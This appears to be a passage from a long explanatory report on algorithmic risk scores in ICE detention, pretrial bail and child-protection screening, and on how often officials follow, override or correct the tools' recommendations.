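Other figures in the New York study should be used with caution. Its text gives the 2015 total as 2,316, although the yearly decisions add up to 1,926. A breakdown of detained people by public safety risk adds up to 38,324, more than the number of cases. Another table counts people whom ICE released under "no bond".

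In 2013 the tool recommended detention without bond for half of these people, although the rules then in force reserved that recommendation mainly for people who were in mandatory detention, had an earlier removal order or were in expedited removal. Some people in those categories probably remain in the figures, which makes the percentages for any single year less reliable than the very large changes between years.

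The biggest jump in detention without bond came in 2015, two years before ICE removed the release recommendation. It rose from 60% of decisions to 92%, while releases fell from 26% to 6%. The tool had seldom recommended release even before then. In 2013 supervisors released almost sixteen times as many people as the tool recommended releasing, but by 2017 they were releasing only half as many as it recommended.

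People with low scores on both scales give a better test of the 2017 change, because they were the only ones the tool could still recommend for release. In 2014 ICE detained 35% of them without bond (116 of 331). That share rose to 61% in 2016 (73 of 120), 86% in 2017 (230 of 266) and 96% in 2018 (158 of 164). The study's text gives the share as 100% for 2018 and 2019, but its table shows a few releases in both years.

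Among people with high scores on both scales, ICE detained 84% without bond in 2014 (437 of 520) and 99% in 2018 (867 of 877). The gap between the safest and riskiest groups shrank from 49 percentage points to about 2.5, so by 2018 a person's risk level made almost no difference to whether ICE detained them without bond.

The figures are consistent with the new settings having had an effect, but they aren't enough to separate the effect of a missing recommendation from that of the secretary's orders. The two large shifts coincided with new enforcement policies, which affected both whom ICE arrested and what it told its staff to do. Supervisors had also begun detaining more low-risk people before June 2017.

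The outcome was similar outside New York. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found from national data that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level.

### Did enforcement priorities replace risk?

Evans and Koulish accuse ICE of keeping the language of risk while using the tool to detain the people it most wanted to deport. They also argue that detention unrelated to danger or flight risk is unconstitutional, though they call that analysis preliminary.

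The charge is strongest for flight risk. Earlier versions gave a recent arrival credit for having a family and a settled address, but the 2015 version gave so many points to the date of entry that these ties hardly counted. That weighting could be defended on the grounds that recent arrivals tend to have weaker ties and so may be more likely to disappear, but the earlier versions had already measured those ties directly. The 2015 version also ignored whether a person had absconded before, which is hard to explain if the aim was to predict absconding.

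The case is more mixed for public safety. Evans and Koulish point out that ICE scored drunk driving and domestic violence in two ways. Either offence earned 7 points in the tool's assessment of whether to recommend detention. Its assessment of how secure a facility the person needed left out those points and used the offence's severity grade, which was low or moderate. Evans and Koulish conclude that ICE knew the higher score exaggerated the danger. But the scores could also differ because detention itself reduces the danger. A drunk driver may be a serious danger on the road but not in a cell, and a violent husband is separated from his wife while ICE detains him. Even so, ICE lacked evidence that 7 was the right number, or that a charge without a conviction should count as much as a conviction.

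ICE answers such criticism by saying that the tool only advises and officers make the final decision. In its first instructions to staff, ICE wrote that the tool "does not replace local bond guidance and discretion". The early New York figures support this claim, since supervisors released hundreds of people whom the tool had not recommended for release.

Supervisors could still set bonds after the tool stopped recommending them, but New York's supervisors set only one in 2016, down from 559 in 2014. ICE may have told them to stop, or they may have found it easier to follow the tool's recommendation. Either way, their discretion did little to offset the change.

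The final decision also depends on what the supervisor knows. In 2015, a supervisor who didn't look up the underlying factors would see just "high flight risk" for someone whose only flight risk factor was the date they entered the US.

In their national study, Koulish and Evans conclude that ICE officers successfully resisted political appointees' attempts to limit detention, and that who applies the rules may matter more than how they are written. If they are right, restoring the 2012 settings would not by itself bring back the 2013 release rates.

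### Detention policy and the tool in late 2026

A newer policy has made risk scores irrelevant for many of the people they once covered. A July 2025 memo ended bond hearings for people who entered without inspection and stated that they can leave custody during their removal cases only on parole, which the department grants at its discretion (ICE, 2025). Only people who became deportable after the government formally admitted them can still get an ordinary custody decision with the possibility of bond.

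The woman with the drug conviction entered unlawfully, so under this policy ICE would hold her without a bond hearing whatever her score. Neither her family ties nor even a clean record would change that. If she had arrived on a visa and overstayed, ICE could still release her or set a bond.

Most of the hundreds of court rulings against the policy concerned individual detainees, but Judge Sykes ruled in a class action covering migrants nationwide. She barred the use of an immigration appeals board decision that supported the policy. Dawn's *Trump admin expands ICE authority to detain refugees* reports that she accused the administration of continuing to refuse bond hearings despite her earlier ruling.

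On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute. It will decide whether the administration can detain tens of thousands of immigrants without bond hearings (CBS News, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*, 2026). In a separate case, it will decide whether people in removal proceedings because of criminal convictions or alleged ties to terrorism are entitled to a bond hearing once their detention becomes "unreasonably prolonged" (Law360, *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens*). That case could matter to the woman if ICE had cited her drug conviction as a ground for removal.

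ICE held 66,978 people on 9 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The highest annual average between fiscal years 1996 and 2025 was about 60,000.

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the Risk Classification Assessment, or whether it ever restored the release recommendation, which Koulish and Evans described in 2021 as "suspended". Officials were using the tool in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when the department's inspector general counted releases that went against its recommendations to detain. If the Supreme Court rejects the mandatory detention policy, ICE will again have to make individual custody decisions for people who entered without inspection, and the settings of whatever tool it uses will directly affect those decisions.

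## What have courts done with pretrial risk scores?

Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment control only the recommendation table, whereas ICE controlled every setting and its own supervisors made the decisions. Dozens of US jurisdictions give the tool's results to their judges, according to *Triage Score* (2026), a paper that proposes a different kind of tool. Pretrial officers check the defendant's record and prepare a report for the court, and a judge decides. Officers and judges both often depart from the tool's recommendation, though not always in the same direction.

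### From score to advice in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA in April 2017 for the first hearing after an arrest. The commissioner, the judicial officer who runs these hearings, chooses between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, the defendant goes home without paying but may owe money later for missing court or breaking another condition. With a cash bond, the defendant stays in jail until someone deposits the full amount. Wisconsin law also allowed detention without bond, but the procedure was so burdensome that Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, had no record of anyone trying to use it. Commissioners who wanted to keep someone in jail set a high cash bond instead, so a cash bond was the closest the county's table came to recommending detention.

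*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified version of the county's first table. The table recommends a signature bond if the scores for missed court and for a new arrest are both below 5, and cash bail if either is 5 or 6. It also recommends cash bail, whatever the scores, if the current charge is on a list of serious violent offences, the defendant was extradited, or the defendant has a PSA violence flag. The full version divides cash bail into three bands: up to $500, $501 to $2,500, and more than $2,500.

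Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for stealing a bicycle. He has one earlier conviction, for misdemeanour battery, which brought no jail sentence. He has no other charges pending and has never missed a court date. His points are as follows.

| | Missed court | New arrest | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an earlier conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction was violent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Current charge (theft) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
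| Total points | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Result | Score of 2 | Score of 2 | No flag |

Both scores are the second lowest possible, and the table recommends a signature bond. If he had missed one court date in the past two years, his missed-court score would be 4 and the recommendation would stay the same. A second missed date would raise the score to 5, and the table would recommend cash bail.

Now suppose police arrest the same man for shoving someone in a bar. A violent current charge adds 2 points to his violence total, bringing it to 4, the threshold for the flag. His other two scores are still 2, but the table now recommends cash bail.

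The charge list can override even lower scores. A 40-year-old woman with no record scores 1 on both scales, but if prosecutors charge her with a listed offence, the table recommends cash bail for her too. It does the same for someone extradited from another state to face a minor charge, although the PSA assigns no points for extradition.

Many places have rules of this kind. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, reproduces New Jersey's 2018 table and notes that it came with extra instructions for particular charges. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance describes tables that set risk against the severity of the charge, with detention as an option where both are high. There is a reasonable case for such rules, because a serious charge can bring a long sentence, which gives a defendant a reason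 to flee. The only fact about the current charge that the PSA uses is whether it is violent. But validating the scores does not test these rules or any other part of the table.

The outcome for the man in the bar also depends on who decides whether a shove is violent. APPR requires courts to use the researchers' definitions, but Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that some places were less strict. The PSA's categories do not match local criminal codes exactly, so someone has to decide which offences belong in each category. One pretrial manager in a rural county complained that the state agency had told jurisdictions to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted most of the hearings in Dane County, had doubts about a definition that covered offences described with words such as "shove" or "strike" but, as he understood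 it, left out firing a gun into a building.

The automatic step to cash bail also fit poorly with state law. At the time, Wisconsin's statute allowed commissioners to set only as much bail as they needed to ensure that the defendant returned to court. They were supposed to address danger to the public through other conditions. The man in the bar has a low score for missing court, so the table is recommending cash bail for a risk that bail was not supposed to address. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that he paid little attention to the violence flag, partly because it had less to do with whether someone would appear at the next hearing.

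Hanson was sceptical of the table as well. He suspected it came out of a debate about community standards for which the participants had not had enough time to prepare. He called the PSA itself "the best tool I have", but he read it by starting with the missed-court score and the record behind it. A county judge who reviewed bail later in some cases used the printout in much the same way, looking at the two scores and their inputs and mostly ignoring the recommendation.

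Dane County has since changed its table, as Ben-Michael and colleagues noted in February 2022, so research on the 2017 version describes rules that the county no longer applies. The county also changed the conditions of release while researchers were studying the tool. Until 30 June 2017, it required drug testing for every defendant, and its pretrial caseworkers could impose GPS or alcohol monitoring on their own authority. From that date, drug testing and monitoring both required an order from a judge or commissioner. This made a signature bond less intrusive for many people, although no score or recommendation had changed. More revisions may follow, because APPR has selected the county for a twelve-month review of its pretrial system, according to a 2026 county announcement carried by WisPolitics.

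### Kentucky's reform and how it faded

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so its judges were used to risk scores long before the PSA existed. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges avoid setting money bail for anyone who scored below a cut-off.

A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, compared bail decisions before and after the state made risk assessment mandatory. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger rise among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

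An evaluation that ended in 2012 would have shown a success because it would have missed the later return to earlier practice. A comparison over time can't rule out every other cause of that return, such as Kentucky's replacement of its own tool with the PSA in 2013, in the middle of the period. But a gradual return is what one would expect if judges had complied at first and then lost interest. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interprets Stevenson's results this way and links the decline to fading support from the court bureaucracy.

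In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright studied which defendants benefited from the same reform. Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same level of risk, and that judges in whiter counties changed their practice more than judges in counties with larger Black populations. A statewide rule that made the same recommendation for the same score could therefore widen the racial gap, because of both judges' decisions in individual cases and where defendants lived.

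Albright's comparison shows that a court can't assume equal treatment just because its table gives equal recommendations. It doesn't prove that individual judges discriminated, because two people with the same score can differ in ways that a judge may legitimately consider, such as the facts of the alleged crime.

### How often do judges follow the advice?

More recent figures from Dane County differ from Kentucky's. In *Pretrial Justice Collaborative Descriptive & Racial Disparity Analysis* (2023), the research organisation MDRC examined more than 5,300 cases from June 2017 to February 2021 in which judicial officers had seen the recommendation. The officers rarely set stricter conditions than recommended. They were less likely to follow the recommendation for Black defendants, whose conditions matched it in 28.3% of 2,555 cases. But here the departures tended to help Black defendants, who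 were more likely than others to get less restrictive conditions than recommended.

The table itself may be part of the reason. If it recommended strict conditions for Black defendants more often, judges had more room to be lenient with them, because nobody can soften a recommendation that is already at the minimum. The final decisions are consistent with this explanation. Across all the cases that the county assessed in those years, Black defendants were still slightly more likely than white defendants to get cash bail. A count of lenient departures would therefore give too favourable a picture of how the court treated them. (In the county's randomised trial, access to the tool moved decisions modestly towards its advice but had no measurable effect on later arrests, missed hearings or time in jail, as Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the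 Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report.)

*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the recent studies. It covers 8,486 people booked into jail in a county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018. Judges followed the tool's recommendation in 53% of cases.

| Recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
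|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,515 | 352 | 1,867 |
| Detain | 3,635 | 2,984 | 6,619 |
| All | 5,150 | 3,336 | 8,486 |

Judges followed 81% of the recommendations to release someone but only 45% of those to detain. They went against the recommendation in 3,987 cases, and in 91% of these they released someone despite a recommendation to detain them.

The county's table, which APPR calls a release conditions matrix, had no option to detain anyone. The recommendations in the study came from pretrial officers, who could advise detention anyway and did so for 78% of defendants, including 52% of those with the lowest possible score for missing court. The 53% therefore measures how often judges agreed with the officers, not with the table. If the officers had kept to the table's options, they would have recommended some form of release for every defendant, and judges would have agreed on release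 in 61% of cases.

In the same data, judges' departures from officers' recommendations roughly halved the detention rate for both groups but barely changed the gap between them. Officers recommended detention for 80% of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour and 66% of white people, a gap of 14 percentage points. Judges detained 41% and 28%, a gap of 13 points.

Judges elsewhere have been stricter than the tool recommended. Bechtel and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Copp and colleagues of another large south-eastern district, which used Virginia's risk tool. Judges there followed the recommendation in fewer than half of cases and frequently added restrictions or financial conditions.

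For *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 virtual detention hearings in a single New Jersey courtroom. They report that judges often departed from the PSA's recommendations. The judges detained most defendants or released them under the most restrictive monitoring, including defendants whom the tool rated as lower risk. Departures were linked to signs of danger, such as the number of alleged offences and whether the defendant was already under monitoring. These hearings are not typical of the state's arrests, because New Jersey holds a detention hearing when a prosecutor asks the court to keep someone in jail. The sample therefore leaves out people whom prosecutors were content to see released.

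Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey covering 30 jurisdictions in which 80% of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their release decisions. These judges may still depart from it frequently, since a judge can consider a score and then decide against it. A third of the judges considered the loss of discretion one of the tool's weaknesses.

### Overrides before the hearing

Pretrial officers recommend detention much more often than judges order it. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. All 35 of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which has a table that combines a risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation. An officer who disagrees can enter a different recommendation and write a short justification for the court.

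Some officers used this power to protect themselves. One described advising against bond for people accused of rape, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency if one of them attacked someone after release. The officer preferred to "let the judge override me". Another advised against bond in child sex cases because of how a release would look, while acknowledging that these defendants often had no record. If officers in Bechtel's county reasoned the same way, they would have recommended detention widely and left judges to release people. The figures fit that pattern, but the study has no evidence of the officers' motives.

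Other officers had the defendant's welfare in mind. One thought that a homeless person who used heroin every day was safer in jail than on the street, where an overdose might kill them. The tool does not measure that danger, because it predicts missed hearings and new arrests. A third view was that nobody should override the tool, since it works best when officers apply it as designed.

Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and describing "mitigating" or "aggravating" circumstances in the report. This can lead a judge to decide against the recommendation, but it doesn't count as an override. The state questioned one officer who overrode the tool very often, but it did not sanction him.

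Officers can also change the inputs. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between a favourable and an unfavourable recommendation, he would alter the entries for employment or drug history to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, he sometimes kept the new entry if he thought it was legitimate. The judge's report would then show an ordinary recommendation from the tool, and there would be no record of an override.

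The scoring rules leave enough room for interpretation that two defendants in the same circumstances can get different scores from different officers, each of whom may sincerely believe they followed the manual. In Virginia, one officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, including informal work, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual also lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but sets no limit on how long ago the treatment took place.

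Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial staff suspected that guards sometimes falsely reported that defendants had declined interviews because the guards didn't want to arrange them. A public defender said that courts then held the missing interview against the client. The PSA avoids this problem because it needs no interview. Kentucky also calculates its PSA scores in state-run call centres, which makes scoring more uniform. But officers in Kentucky still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and Riley found that these reports give them considerable scope to persuade a judge to override the recommendation.

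### The judges' reasons

Judges see information that the scores leave out. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. The courts used four different tools, and judges complained that scores could be too low or too high. One judge objected that her court's tool ignored weapons, victims and juvenile records. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score whom police had caught with an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than a standard one. The same judge described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history that she thought had little bearing on him now.

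Dane County's hearings routinely produce this kind of information. In the morning, an assistant from the public defender's office tries to interview each new arrestee about how long they have lived in the county and whether they have family there or a job. None of these is among the PSA's nine factors. The defence lawyer can raise these facts at the hearing. If they persuade the commissioner to set a signature bond where the table advises cash bail, the departure reflects evidence that the PSA does not include.

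Judges also have a legal duty to decide each case. Wisconsin's statute required commissioners to consider factors including the gravity of the offences, the possible penalty and the defendant's record. The judges in Esthappan's study said they had to protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring the defendant back to court. A judge who copied the table would be leaving that decision to the officials who wrote it, who had never seen the defendant. Some laws also require officials to explain their decisions, which gives a judge another reason to consider more than the score.

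This duty is hard to fulfil in the time available. Greiner and colleagues found that a first hearing in Dane County typically lasted three to seven minutes, and that the lawyers on both sides usually received the PSA printout only minutes before the session began. One of Esthappan's judges said the score was most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. He also said he needed to understand how the tool reached a high score before he could agree with it. On busy days, he was therefore relying on the score when he had no time to check it.

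Esthappan argues that judges use scores selectively to give their decisions legitimacy, especially punitive ones, though one judge admitted citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. In the hearings he observed, judges often opened by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from a score, they said they were ruling "despite the" score and added a brief moral assessment of the case. The interviews are limited to what judges were willing to say about themselves, and Esthappan's 50 hours of observation all took place in one of the four courts.

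Judges do face more pressure to detain than to release, however. In two of the four counties they stood for re-election, and several said they feared releasing someone who then hurt another person and seeing the case on the news. They faced no comparable scrutiny for detaining people unnecessarily. Esthappan cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) that suggests this pressure affects judges' decisions. After a highly publicised event, such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime, judges became more likely to make harsher decisions than the scores indicated, even though the defendants in front of them had no connection to the case.

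## Do officials correct for bad settings or wrong scores?

Operators can answer criticism of a decision aid's settings by saying that the tool only advises and a person decides. ICE said this, and British police forces said much the same about face matches. If they are right, officials should disagree with the tool more often when its advice gets worse. Researchers can test this when a tool's output changes suddenly but the officials and cases stay about the same.

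### Detention decisions before and after 5 June 2017

On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped its tool from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before that date with decisions just after it. The people ICE arrests in one week are usually much like those it arrests in the next, so a sudden change in outcomes probably comes from the change to the tool. The homeland security secretary's orders, which complicate the New York figures, came four months earlier and probably don't explain a sudden drop in June. However, an unpublished instruction that took effect on the same day could have caused one.

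The chance of release, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Hausman also finds that the tool, which could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. ICE cut referrals by two-thirds at the same time, so the woman with the drug conviction, whose case the tool had been referring since 2014, may have lost her referral too.

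Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors offset even that by becoming more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. To keep the old release rate, officers needed to release about five more people in every hundred. The tool was recommending detention for more than ninety of that hundred, so officers would have had to override only about one more detention recommendation in eighteen.

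According to Hausman, the same officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time, but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. It is therefore hard to argue that they simply trusted the software too much. After June 2017, the tool no longer recommended release, the advice they had usually rejected. Judges in criminal courts tend to show the opposite pattern of overrides. Hausman cites figures showing that they overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. He knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode advice to detain.

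He notes that ICE's data lack demographic information, so he cannot say whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. He also says he cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of the new flight-risk scores, because ICE changed both at the same time. An officer who detained someone in July 2017 might have been responding to a higher flight-risk score, to the recommendation, or to both.

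### A new recommendation for the same score

Kentucky's bail reform of June 2011 makes that separation possible, because the state added a recommendation without changing the scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the state used a single fixed tool. The tool gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A pretrial officer described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk.

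Before the law, judges required no money in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The rate then rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, with no similar rise among high-risk cases.

Part of that rise could have come from another change in the law, which made it mandatory to discuss the risk level. This had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the risk level for the first time. Albright therefore compared people on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, where a defendant with 13 points got the lenient recommendation but one with 14 did not. After the law, bail without money was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the label changes at that line and people above it are more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage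 points for the recommendation.

Albright then estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so relative to that baseline, the recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line.

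A second check used defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to recognise that these defendants were low risk, and they already set bail without money for 66% of them. That rate still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points.

Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", so the effort of doing so can't explain much of the effect. Albright's explanation is that judges risk more blame for releasing someone than for detaining someone, and a recommendation to release lets them share that blame with the legislature. By the same reasoning, a judge who releases someone against advice to detain risks more blame than a judge who had no advice. ICE's change would then have made each release riskier for the ICE officer who ordered it.

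The bail records show that judges responded to something other than the forecast, but not what they feared. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set policy. Albright states the conclusion more broadly in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, describing recommendations as "changing the cost of certain decisions".

Evidence from elections makes blame a more plausible explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges learn nothing new about a defendant from an approaching election, but a mistake then carries more political risk.

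Kentucky also shows how much the choice of threshold can shape policy. In Albright's data, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been setting bail without money in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, Kentucky would have had to put the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. The state wanted more lenient bail and used the recommendation to get it, just as ICE later used one to increase detention. The data end in 2013, so they don't cover the return to old habits that Stevenson found by 2016.

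### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Kentucky's scores were calculated consistently, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what officials do when a score is wrong. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using government records about the family. If a child scores 18 or more for risk of being removed from home, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

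Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some facts. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers saw and did up to December 2017.

The workers had been taking the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% before. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

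Call workers did better still when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they ordered one about as often whatever the displayed score was, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who visited these families tended to agree with the call workers. They opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families in the 11 to 15 range, compared with 15% of the others.

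These results are encouraging, but the workers corrected errors unevenly. They still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, and outside the highest range of scores, an exaggerated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated. A "correct" score is also only what the tool would have produced from the right data, and it may still be a poor guide to a child's safety.

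The workers also seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it. They could read the family's records and the caller's account and reach a sensible decision without suspecting the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records.

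A study of sentencing in Maryland, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, looked at cases where people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Like the call workers, they corrected errors in one direction better than in the other.

### Newer experiments with scores

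The closest recent counterpart to the Allegheny study is a randomised experiment in university admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). It covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

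Showing an applicant's higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 1.1, and officers admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed. The higher score could therefore have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so the result is limited evidence that officers' decisions were independent of the score.

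The university attached no threshold or recommendation to its scores, which were meant to help officers decide which files to read first. The result is therefore weak evidence of what officers would do if the screen recommended rejection. Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation when the score stayed the same, while the admissions officers did not clearly respond to a different score without a recommendation. Judges and admissions officers make different decisions, but the contrast suggests that the recommendation needs at least as much scrutiny as the score.

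*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county that randomly gave child protection teams access to a risk score for some families and withheld it for others. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it, but having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. It did lead them to pay more attention in their discussions to facts the score left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access. The trial shows that staff can use a score without always following it. Because the scores were working as designed, it does not show that staff would catch a faulty one.

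### What helps staff catch an error

The child protection workers had information that did not come from the tool. Allegheny's staff had the call and the county's records. Colorado's tool left out the current allegation, so the teams always knew something important that the score did not reflect. An ICE supervisor, by contrast, could decide from a screen of risk levels and a recommendation without opening the underlying factors.

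Access to the evidence is not enough, though. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although the radiologists could see the image every time, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell when the suggestion was wrong, as follows:

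| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers simulated the system and made it wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in hospitals. They do suggest that experience helps, as do other studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Allegheny's call workers had learned to make decisions before the county introduced its tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. An agency could gradually lose the protection of experience through staff turnover.

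Time probably matters too, since research on other kinds of automation links time pressure to excessive reliance. But none of these field studies varied how long officials had to decide. Kentucky's judges and Colorado's teams both decided within minutes. The Colorado teams had about five members, who could divide the work of looking up records and then had to agree on a decision. This may have partly offset the time pressure.

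Rank and job security seem to matter more, though low-ranking officials don't always follow the tool. Allegheny's call workers needed permission to decline a "mandatory" investigation, but they declined about a third, so their supervisors must often have agreed. Colorado's workers faced no professional repercussions for not using the tool. ICE's supervisors became stricter just as officers began to disagree slightly more. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never released people against the tool's advice.

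Officers in ICE's New York office can be roughly compared with immigration judges, who are more independent. The office had departed from the tool in less than 1% of cases since 2017, according to The Intercept (2020). According to a lawsuit against the office, immigration judges later released about 40% of detained people on bond. The judges' independence may not be the only reason for the gap. They decided without the tool's summary, heard arguments that officers did not, and may have seen a different mix of cases.

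The last condition is that the error is visible in a single case. A call worker who sees a score of 4 beside a long record of abuse has reason to doubt the score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to check. ICE's 2017 change was easy to notice in some cases, because supervisors could see that the tool rated someone low risk on both scales but no longer recommended release. In New York, they still detained nearly all of these people, so noticing a problem helps only if officials are willing and free to act on it.

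Officials have no error to notice when a threshold is lowered, because every score is still correct. If Allegheny had started labelling investigations mandatory at a score of 15 instead of 18, a family with a score of 16 would have had a fairly troubling record that seemed to justify the label.

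## Do overrides make decisions better or worse?

If a judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They see an outcome, or "label", only for the people judges release, and judges do not choose those people at random. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the same system that researchers hope to improve.

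### Estimating what detained people would have done

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants the same low risk score and recommends releasing them all. Judge A releases 800 and detains 200. Of the 800 she releases, 80 (10%) miss court or are arrested again before their cases end. Researchers call either outcome misconduct. Was she right to detain the other 200?

We can't tell from the court's records, which list 800 releases and 80 failures, how many of the 200 people the judge detained would have failed if released. If they were as likely to fail as the released people with the same score, 20 would have failed, and she jailed 180 people needlessly. But she may have detained them because of something the score left out, such as a threat against a witness, and perhaps 100 of them would have failed. Or she may have reacted to tattoos and bad manners, and only 10 would have.

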